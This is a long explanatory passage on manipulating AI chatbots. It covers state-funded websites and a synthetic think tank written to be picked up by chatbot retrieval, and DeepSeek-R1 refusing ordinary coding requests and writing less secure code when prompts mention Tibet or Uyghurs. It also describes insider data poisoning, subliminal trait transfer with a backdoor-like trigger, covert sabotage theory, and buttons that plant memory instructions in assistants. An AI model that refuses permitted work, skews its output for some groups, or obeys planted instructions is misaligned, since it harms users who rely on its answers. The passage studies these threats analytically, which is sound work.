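The contract's total value is less clear. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts it at $46.5 million. The June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, a total of $31.5 million. Adding $6 million and $9 million for the earlier periods gives $46.5 million. But Sludge (2026) reports that a December 2025 update raised the original contract from $6 million to $9 million. If so, the $46.5 million figure counts the first $6 million twice, and the total is $40.5 million.

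Either way, the sum covers more than influencing chatbots. The June filing lists every payment as "Digital Advertising" and describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, with no separate amount for websites or AI. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the firm also runs advertisements and a text-messaging campaign. Some news reports, including Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), nevertheless treat the whole sum as the cost of the chatbot project.

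Axios reports that the team worked with Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, to create nine websites with content designed to suit AI platforms. The team also built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. Pages did best when they had solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reported at least 11 sites. In a comment that described retrieval rather than training, Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but that a publisher can make its facts more likely to come up when someone asks a question.

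Parscale's team says that popular chatbots now use information from the sites, but it has not released any data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. In July 2026, Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The chatbot reportedly answered "Yes", with one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the sites.

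Drop Site's headline says the campaign is working. The Perplexity answer shows that a paid site can become a chatbot's leading source, but not that the site changed the answer, since Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without it. The article also mentions the finding about 250 malicious documents, but that finding concerned backdoors, not a model's opinions about Gaza.

Each site carries a legally required notice at the foot of the page saying that Clock Tower X distributes the material for the State of Israel. When Drop Site asked chatbots about the latest news from one of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the connection, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

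### A think tank for chatbots

A second Israeli project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, began publishing in August 2026. The New York media company Piro created it on behalf of Israel's government advertising agency, though it looks like an American think tank. It produced more than half a million words in nine days, and 73 of its first hundred reports in two days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*. The reports have no named authors, and most of their titles are questions that someone might type into a chatbot. One of the reports on file with the Justice Department, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), argues that the leading models show measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups.

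The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in Piro's filings. One is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", and its largest item is $400,000 for video production. The other is for a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative". The filings don't show which work order covered Hanover, so its cost could be a small part of the $1 million.

Piro's agreement doesn't mention AI as a target, and Piro co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the work puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record. But Piro's website offers "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that Hanover's site includes a file that makes the site easier for language models to read.

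Unlike the Pravda network, Hanover admits who pays for it. It says it does not claim to be independent or neutral, and some of its reports contradict the Israeli government. In one, Hanover says there is only weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, a theory Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted. Not all of its material is disinformation, but a user who gets Hanover's selection of facts from a chatbot may not realise that a party to the conflict paid for it.

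Hanover's reports reached some chatbots within weeks, which again points to retrieval. CTech reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing them. When the Jerusalem Post asked several chatbots whether the Israeli army is the most moral army, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. The question is nearly identical to the title of a Hanover report, which probably helped. The war in Gaza is one of the most heavily covered subjects, but few pages answer that exact question, so a publisher can find a small void even in a crowded subject by choosing the right wording.

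Israel has spent at least $100 million on influencing American opinion since 2023, according to a Politico estimate reported by Gizmodo, and only part of that went to content for chatbots. The public knows about this spending because the contractors work in the United States and registered there. A government that does the same work from home, or uses contractors who don't register, leaves no such record, so Israel's prominence in the filings doesn't show that other governments are spending less.

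## What can a state do beyond publishing text?

The Pravda network and Israel's contractors can publish as many pages as they like, but crawlers, filters and search rankings determine whether an AI system receives any of them. A government can avoid that uncertainty if it has legal authority over a developer, an agent on the developer's staff, or influence over the data and models the developer builds on.

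### Power over domestic developers

A government can use its laws to influence how models are trained, without needing secret access. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) cites China's interim rules on generative AI, which require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Such powers extend to every stage of training, including post-training, which web publishers can't reach. The developer knows about this influence, so it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, but a foreign user may not know about it.

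One public case fits these rules. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In the reasoning it writes out before answering, R1 would plan the code in detail and then refuse. CrowdStrike ran the openly released model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals came from the model's parameters. The refusals don't show what, if anything, an official asked DeepSeek to do.

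### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike found the refusals while testing whether politically sensitive words changed the security of the code that R1 did write. The researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They wrote each task in 121 versions and sent each version five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and against those scores the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

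When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The difference is about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs were also associated with significantly less secure code.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws were milder when they asked R1 for a football fan club's website.

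The Tibet figure probably overstates the effect. Each version of the wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. The increase is also the largest CrowdStrike reports among 121 versions, and the most extreme of many results is usually due partly to luck. Several related phrases had a similar effect, which is better evidence than any single rate.

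CrowdStrike says it can't establish the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on something narrow unintentionally changes its behaviour elsewhere. If R1 learned to associate "Uyghurs" with bad things in political answers, it might also write insecure code when the word appears in a programming task.

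R1 might also write worse code for any group it has learned to treat as dangerous, whatever the Chinese government thinks of that group. CrowdStrike included the phrase "run by the Islamic State", which could help test this, but its account gives no rate for that phrase. A saboteur would presumably want a stronger effect than 8 percentage points, though a weak effect is easier to deny.

### Staff, suppliers and open models

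To influence a foreign developer from inside, a state needs someone with permission to change the training data or the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions "well-placed or extorted insiders" who tamper with either. Such a person could add examples after the filters have run, or during fine-tuning, when a small number of examples can have a large effect. The experiments that planted backdoors with a few hundred documents assumed roughly this kind of access.

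A state could act through a supplier, which needs only a contract to write, label or rate training examples. The supplier can influence only the data it delivers, which the customer can inspect. A state could also release a model or dataset openly and wait for others to build on it. That requires no access to anyone's systems, and a hidden behaviour could spread to many products, but the state can't choose who downloads the files.

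There is little public evidence that states have used these routes. Hershkovitz considers insiders, labelling work and model-sharing sites plausible routes, but none of his four representative cases involves a state using them. One case is Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted through conversation, and another is the Pravda network. The other two are research demonstrations, one on Wikipedia and image datasets and one on a model for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin. Four cases can't rule out others, and both the victims and the perpetrators of an insider attack would have reasons to keep quiet.

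CrowdStrike found that R1's behaviour could spread to a model built from another company's work. It tested a smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama trained further on R1's answers, and found largely the same pattern, often more extreme. The simplest explanation is that R1's answers openly contained the bias, but experiments since 2025 have shown that a trait can also pass between models when the training text contains no visible sign of it.

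### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but fine-tuning makes it more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

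In the 2025 experiments, this worked when the teacher and student started from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect almost disappeared when the student was Alibaba's Qwen and the numbers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that training gives the teacher its love of cats by shifting its parameters by a small amount *d*. The shift also slightly changes the teacher's output on other subjects, including numbers. Call that change *Jd*, where *J* describes how each output depends on each parameter. A student with the same starting parameters learns to reproduce the changed output by taking a small step of size *η*:

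student's shift ≈ *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

Multiplying this shift by *d* shows how far it points in the teacher's direction:

*d* · (*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η* |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves partly towards it, even if the training text never mentions cats. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different *J* and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation also doesn't strictly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, although the experiments show that such a teacher can influence the student too.

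Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary but makes the effect much stronger. They trained small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, tens of thousands of times. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any student in the comparison group did. The median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students exceeded every student in the comparison group, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

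Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that matched only those frequencies, and the sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the 160-million-parameter models. A person reading the lists would have no reason to suspect them.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they retrained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues got it to work with full retraining, but on a much smaller model.

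The effect can also depend on the instructions that accompany a question. In one test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that called Qwen "ChatGPT". When later asked about favourite animals, Qwen mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same instruction, but in 0.9% with its usual one, which calls it Qwen. This makes the method unreliable for spreading an opinion to everyone, but the instruction works much like a backdoor trigger.

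A state that wanted to use subliminal learning would need to supply fine-tuning data, so an ordinary propaganda site wouldn't be enough. If the target builds on an openly released model, the state can download that model and use it as the teacher. The state may not need the same model, though. Draganov and colleagues used ordinary short answers to pass hidden preferences, including one for the United Kingdom, between different companies' models. Filtering the data did not reliably remove these preferences.

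### Sabotage

A state may also want a rival's AI to work badly. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this aim part of a theory of deterrence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would expect either to be dominated or to face an AI that nobody controls. The rivals would therefore disable the project, and knowing this should deter states from racing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

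"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks possible attacks by severity, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Poisoning is a form of covert sabotage. It could make the finished AI perform disappointingly without revealing that anyone had attacked it. The paper compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and suggests that states improve their ability to poison data and corrupt models to avoid resorting to missiles.

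Publishing web pages would be a poor way to do general damage to a model. The theory of Halder and colleagues implies that such damage depends on the poisoned share of the model's data, and an outsider would struggle to make that share large. An insider who can alter the parameters, or the data for a late stage of training, has a better chance.

Secrecy also weakens the deterrent. A developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failed training run will probably fix what it can and try again, so the attack delays the rival without deterring it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by saying that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but a developer still wouldn't know from a general warning which of its failures were attacks.

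Critics have questioned whether deterrence through threats of sabotage would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) asks how vulnerable large state-backed AI projects really are to cyberattack. It argues that if they became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also places model poisoning on an escalation ladder and accepts that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. But it expresses considerable uncertainty about whether such a regime is likely, how it would work and how stable it would be.

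Sabotaging an army's AI requires a different kind of poison. A model that always performed badly would fail its tests and never enter service, so a saboteur would want one that passes them and fails in a crisis. Hershkovitz lists targeting, surveillance and intelligence assessments among the uses at risk. Even the suspicion of such an attack could help the saboteur. Hershkovitz points out that dormant poison leaves defenders unsure whether a model is clean, and commanders who doubt a system may stop using it when they need it most.

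### The Chinese ministry's figures

Governments have issued public warnings about poisoned data. In May 2025, a joint information sheet, IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), gave guidance on securing training data. On 5 August that year, China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage, published a warning on the messaging service WeChat. The ministry said that harmful output can rise by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text is false, but attributed this only to "research" (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*).

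The most likely source is a New York University study led by Alber and published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, the study tested whether deliberate poisoning could make medical models spread misinformation. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and added them to copies of the Pile, a public training collection. The technology site TechSpot reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives a different figure for the study: a 4.8% increase in harmful answers at the same level of misinformation.

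Neither account includes the 11.2% figure, so the match isn't certain, but a larger effect from ten times as much misinformation would be plausible. If this is the source, the ministry turned a finding about planted medical falsehoods into a general claim about false text. The figure is also ambiguous without a starting rate. If 10% of answers were harmful before, an 11.2% increase could mean 11.1% or 21.2% afterwards.

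Much of the ministry's warning, as Zou reports it, concerns pollution that may be unintentional, such as low-quality sources and AI-generated falsehoods that end up in later training data. Zhang Xi, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Zou that hostile actors also inject content contrary to China's core socialist values. His example was foreign-made models that had produced separatist content about Tibet. The example shows that the models gave answers Beijing rejects, but they could have learned those answers from ordinary foreign reporting. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, said that malicious acts are usually isolated rather than coordinated.

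### Who did it?

If a developer's new model performs poorly or praises a foreign government, the developer has to find out whether anyone attacked the model before asking who is responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A political slant may only reflect state-controlled news in the training data.

The developer could retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the two versions, but this is expensive and requires knowing which data to suspect. That data is hard to identify if the poison is a list of numbers, or if the trait came from another company's model whose makers didn't know about it.

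Even if the comparison identifies the documents responsible, it doesn't show who planted them. A model's parameters contain no record of who wrote the text, and the text may be anonymous or have passed through several datasets. Its content may suggest a motive, but pro-Russian articles could come from the Russian government, a contractor, a sympathiser or someone trying to frame Russia. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution as immature and costly, and lists it among the field's open research problems.

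Better evidence usually comes from outside the model, from access logs, payments, contracts or witnesses. The contractors' own filings showed who paid for Israel's websites more firmly than any analysis of a chatbot's answers could have.

Hendrycks and colleagues see the lack of obvious traces as an advantage because it lets a state disrupt a dangerous project with little diplomatic fallout. But a government that expects covert sabotage and can't tell it from a failed training run could retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

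## Why does it pay to manipulate an AI adviser?

An attacker whom nobody can identify has little to fear from penalties, but manipulation is still worthwhile only if it brings in more than it costs. For one month, the sum is:

net gain = *N* × Δ*p* × *v* − *c* − *qF*

Here *N* is the number of decisions people consult the adviser about, Δ*p* is the change in the probability that a user makes the choice the manipulator favours, and *v* is what each such choice is worth to the manipulator. The campaign costs *c* and carries a probability *q* of a penalty *F*.

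Take an invented example. People ask an assistant 1,000,000 questions a month about which blood-pressure monitor to buy. A manufacturer's campaign raises the share who buy its monitor by 2 percentage points, and it makes $40 on each one:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × $40 = $800,000 a month

If the campaign costs $100,000 a month and carries a 5% monthly chance of a $1 million fine, the manufacturer still gains $650,000. It would break even with a shift of less than 0.4 points. A larger fine would reduce the gain only if the manufacturer had to pay it. In the model of human advisers in *When Liability is Not Enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022), firms respond to stricter adviser liability by paying bigger bonuses, and the advice stays just as biased.

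A shift of 2 percentage points is also hard to notice. Suppose the assistant used to recommend the monitor in 30% of its answers and now does so in 32%. A tester would need about 8,400 answers from before the change and another 8,400 from after it to have an 80% chance of telling the difference from noise.

### One adviser for many people

How much manipulation changes users' choices depends roughly on how much it changes the adviser's recommendations and how many users follow them. If half of users do what the assistant recommends, a 4-percentage-point shift in recommendations shifts purchases by 2 points. Growing reliance on AI therefore increases the incentive to manipulate it in two ways. If people ask twice as many questions and are twice as likely to follow the answers, the same planted page changes four times as many choices and takes no more work to write.

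Influencing human advisers is harder to scale than influencing an AI assistant. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models markets for financial products and health services in which suppliers compete to influence the intermediaries who advise consumers, through disclosed commissions or hidden kickbacks. A supplier who wants to influence a thousand brokers has to pay each of them, and any of them might refuse or report the offer. An AI assistant takes no payment, and one page that its search tool selects can influence its answers to everyone who asks. The company that runs the assistant may not know this has happened.

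When people share an adviser, they also lose a common way of catching bad advice, which is to compare it with advice from someone else. Separate advisers make different mistakes, so a buyer who asks two friends may hear two different recommendations and wonder why. If both friends asked the same assistant, they may repeat the same bad recommendation, and the buyer may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

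For a state, *v* is usually not a sum of money, and it may not grow steadily with the number of people influenced. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500,000 voters ask an assistant about an election and manipulation moves 2% of them from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 switched votes change the gap between the candidates by 20,000. This decides the election if the favored candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 20,000 votes, and does not change the result if not. A company, by contrast, profits from every extra sale, so even a weak campaign can pay for itself. Some of a state's other aims, such as reducing foreign support for an enemy, are more gradual but hard to measure.

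States have reasons to accept a campaign that a company would reject. They don't need to make a profit, they can wait years for text to enter training data, and foreign courts can seldom fine them. Because they can't count sales, they may also keep paying for a campaign that doesn't work. Israel's contractor Clock Tower X, for example, has released no data showing that its websites work.

### When the client knows about the bias

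The payoff calculation takes for granted that biased advice changes what people do. In the standard economic theory of biased advice, it often doesn't, because the person receiving the advice allows for the bias. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a game between an adviser who knows something and a client who has to act on it. For example, the client may want to know what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share, *x*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser sends a message, which costs nothing and which the client can't verify, and the client then chooses a share *a*. Their losses are:

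client's loss = (*a* − *x*)²

adviser's loss = (*a* − *x* − *b*)²

The client wants to invest exactly *x*, while the adviser wants her to invest *x* + *b*. Both know the bias *b*.

The adviser can't credibly report the exact value of *x*. If *b* were 0.05 and the client believed exact figures, an adviser who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. The client would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the adviser would report 0.50, and so on until exact figures carried no information. Vague messages such as "low", "middle" and "high" can still inform the client, because an adviser who wants to exaggerate a little would have to raise the client's estimate by a whole category, which may be too much.

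This condition fixes the boundaries between the categories. A client who hears that *x* lies in a certain interval invests the midpoint. If *x* falls exactly on a boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the adviser's preferred investment, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this through shows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals that together have length 1, the first has length:

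(1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) / *N*

This must be positive, which limits how many intervals can fit. The largest possible number is the smallest integer at or above:

−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/*b*)

For *b* = 0.05 the expression is about 2.70, so the adviser can use three messages. The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with boundaries near 0.133 and 0.467, and the client invests 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. For *b* = 0.25 the expression is exactly 1, so the adviser has only one message, and the client learns nothing and invests 0.5. These are the most informative outcomes the game allows, but there is always an outcome in which the client ignores the adviser.

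The client's choices average 0.5, the same as *x*, so the bias doesn't make her invest more on average. It makes her choices less accurate, which hurts both her and the adviser. At *b* = 0.05, the adviser's average loss is 0.0184, but it would fall to 0.0025 if the adviser could guarantee to report *x* exactly. An adviser with a known bias would therefore be better off without the ability to mislead.

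### When the user does not know

The situation is different if a third party secretly introduces the bias. The company that runs an AI assistant may have no interest in whether a user buys a particular fund, so the user may reasonably assume that *b* is zero. If someone else has manipulated the assistant to report *x* + *b*, and the user believes it, the manipulator gets exactly the investment it wanted.

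A user who trusts a manipulated adviser may lose less than one who knows her adviser is biased. With *b* = 0.05, her average loss is 0.0025 if she believes an answer that is always 0.05 too high, and 0.0159 if she gets the three vague messages. The exaggerated answer still carries information about her own case, which a planted web page usually can't do because its author doesn't know who will ask. If a page persuaded everyone to invest 0.9, users' average loss would be 0.243, nearly three times the loss from having no advice.

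Real audiences include both trusting and suspicious people. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that the suspicious ones don't necessarily protect the rest. In one version of their game, a financial analyst cares only about the average response of many investors. Some take the analyst's forecast literally, and the others know how much the analyst exaggerates and correct for it. If a share *s* of them are credulous, the analyst can report:

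*x* + *b*/*s*

The careful investors work out *x* and act on it, while the credulous ones act on a figure that is too high by *b*/*s*. The average response is *x* + *b*, which is what the analyst wants. If one investor in ten is credulous and *b* is 0.05, the analyst exaggerates by 0.5, and the credulous investors bear all of the error.

This requires a scale with no upper limit, such as a share price, because exaggeration eventually reaches the top of any other scale. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) find that with an upper limit, the outcome approaches the unlimited one as the scale gets longer. More importantly for AI, the careful investors in this game know the bias, but a careful user who merely suspects that someone has manipulated some of an assistant's answers can't subtract the right amount from each one. She can only trust all of them less, and so gets less from the honest answers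 too.

### Language models in the adviser's role

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested how language models play Crawford and Sobel's game. They gave each model the value of *x*, its own bias and the payoff rule, and asked it for a single message to the client. Their preregistered experiment used four models, five levels of bias, three wordings of the instructions and 200 values of *x*, for 12,000 calls in total. They later added four reasoning models and further tests, which brought the total to 39,569.

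The researchers measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the exact value). The averages below leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often:

| Bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
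| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' reports contained far more information than the theory allows, but they weren't entirely honest. The models generally reported the true value *x* plus the bias *b*. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their figures fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

A client who has seen many such messages can subtract *b* from the adviser's figure and recover *x*, so the message does her no harm. The same message is fully effective manipulation if the client takes the figure at face value, because she then makes exactly the choice a biased adviser wants. The researchers scored the game as if every client could correct the figure, so the benchmark does not cover clients who believe it.

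The reasoning models could also play the equilibrium when the researchers told them how many intervals to use. They named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the older models almost never did. But naming intervals usually increased the model's own loss, because exact reports work better when the client can undo the exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the results don't show what the models would do if being vague lowered their loss.

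The benchmark also does not cover outsiders who try to manipulate the assistant. An assistant that repeats a page they planted can mislead its user even if it has no stake in the decision, so a model could score perfectly for honesty and still be easy to manipulate.

### When every seller does it

Rivals can manipulate the same assistant, which may cancel out a company's gain. Chu and Hou (2026) tested this in *Incumbent Advantage* with skincare products on GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. Each list of ten products contained one well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones. When all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials.

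A slightly higher rating was enough to overcome that preference. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand won about half the time if it was rated just 0.075 stars higher. Advertising copy could have a similar effect even when the products were identical. A product won 73% of comparisons when its copy said that dermatologists had helped develop it and cited a nonexistent clinical trial as proof that it worked, about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. Products advertised with warnings of limited stock won only 12%.

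The researchers then gave this kind of text to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands, and left the well-known brand's description neutral throughout:

| Invented brands that optimised | Well-known brand's share of recommendations | Average share for each brand that optimised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

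The first brand to optimise took most of the market. As others copied it, the claim no longer set any brand apart, and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off when everyone does. An invented brand always gained by optimising, whatever the others did, but when all nine optimised, they got only 6.2% of recommendations between them.

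Brands that didn't optimise while a rival did received none of the 1,414 recommendations in the relevant trials. Chu and Hou conclude that a brand may have to optimise or become invisible, but the unoptimised newcomers had received no recommendations even when nobody optimised. Only the well-known brand lost by not optimising, and its share fell by 80 points when a single rival made up a clinical trial. The experiment didn't let this brand respond, although it had the strongest reason to do so.

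Chu and Hou's payoffs also leave out costs. Suppose 100,000 people ask for a moisturiser each month, half of them buy what the assistant recommends, and each sale earns $40. The first brand to optimise would make about $1.6 million a month, but if all nine did, each would make $14,000. If optimising cost $20,000 a month, some brands would stop, and the well-known brand would not fully recover its lead. In a market ten times as large, all nine would keep optimising.

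Rivals' efforts cancel out when they can all use the same technique at similar cost. Users still lose something, because if every brand claims a clinical trial, a brand that has really run one no longer stands out. In a data void, a manipulator may have no rival to cancel out its efforts.

These experiments put the products directly into the prompt, so they give little evidence about whether a search would have found them. In a small test with a retrieval step, when the system retrieved five products and no rival had optimised, the well-known brand never reached the model, so its share fell to zero. Advertising copy hardly improved a product's chance of being retrieved. A company may therefore have to manipulate the search and the answer separately.

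### Competition among the advisers

Competition might protect users if they left a manipulated assistant for a better one. To do that, they would need to notice which assistant gives better results, and their results may depend on what other people's assistants recommend. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models AI providers that each instruct a fixed share of a large population. Users follow these instructions in games against one another, without knowing which provider advises their opponent. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own users.

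A shared adviser changes the outcome of a single game only if it advises people in more than one role, such as buyers and sellers in the same market. In one example, two players each lose 2 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the other loses nothing. Players who decide for themselves would both refuse to cooperate. But a provider that advises 90% of the people in each role tells its users to cooperate, because they mostly play each other. A provider that advises the other 10% tells its users not to cooperate, and they exploit the majority. The large provider's users lose 2.3 on average, while the small provider's users lose only 0.4.

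In another example, three players each choose an option, and those in the majority share a prize. The larger provider's users always do better in this game. A provider's size can therefore make its advice look better or worse than its rival's even when both serve their users as well as they can, so someone who compares results across assistants may reward the wrong one.

If the providers interact repeatedly, they can also come close to sustaining any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. These outcomes include cooperation that helps users, but the result doesn't determine which outcome the providers will reach. A provider that sees too many people choosing the wrong action can't immediately tell whose advice caused it, so Shaki and colleagues have to build random tests into the providers' strategies to identify the source.

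They present all this as theory about a possible future, not a description of today's assistants. They also assume that users don't switch providers, though competition would need them to. In their model, providers always serve their own users, so it doesn't cover a provider that an outsider has secretly biased.

Competition would work best against manipulation that affects only one assistant. Germain's hot-dog page fooled ChatGPT and Google's AI products but not Claude, so a user who compared their answers could have become suspicious. Competition would do little against text that several developers have taken from the same web archive, because switching assistants would not avoid it.

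### Reputation and checking

An adviser who gives bad advice may lose the trust that makes manipulation valuable. *Strategic Reviews* (Mostagir and Siderius, 2021) models a reviewer who can inflate reviews in return for bribes. Consumers learn that the reviews are inaccurate and stop following them, and firms then lose interest in paying. This happens only if users eventually find out how good the product was and connect a bad purchase with the adviser. A buyer soon notices that a phone charger doesn't work, but she may never learn whether another moisturiser would have suited her better, or whether an account she read of a battle was true.

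Even when concern for reputation restrains an adviser, it leaves room for some manipulation. *Free (Ad)vice* (Mitchell, 2017) studies online influencers who mix honest advice with paid endorsements that followers often can't identify. An influencer must give enough good advice to keep followers, but not all of it has to be good. Influencers control this mix themselves, whereas an AI assistant's sources can include text planted by many outsiders. Each outsider profits from their own claim while the AI company bears the damage to its reputation, so they have little reason to hold back. The company has a reason to keep them out, provided it can detect them.

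Concern for reputation can also make advice worse. In Durbin and Iyer's (2009) *Corruptible Advice*, a third party offers secret payments to an adviser who wants to appear incorruptible. An honest adviser might avoid praising a good product for fear of looking bribed, and a payment can then encourage the adviser to tell the truth. This result depends on the adviser receiving the money and weighing it against a reputation, so it gives no reason to think that planted text would improve an AI's advice.

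Manipulation pays less when users check the advice. If half the people in the blood-pressure example reliably caught the manipulation, the manufacturer's gross gain would fall from $800,000 to $400,000 a month. But many people don't seem to check. Shaki and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which participants agreed with an incorrect answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. Checking also requires an independent source, and a user who searches the web may find the same page that misled the assistant.

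The stakes for one person are often too small to justify checking an assistant's advice. Suppose each buyer steered to the wrong monitor loses $30. If manipulation steers an extra 2% of the people who ask, the average loss is 60 cents per person who asks. Hardly anyone would spend an hour comparing monitors to save that, but over a million questions a month, the losses total $600,000.

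## How do companies manipulate the advice that buyers get?

Some companies already act on this incentive by writing to the assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons that open ChatGPT, Copilot or another assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company, for example "as a trusted source for citations". The button puts this text where the user would normally type, so the assistant receives it as if the user had written it.

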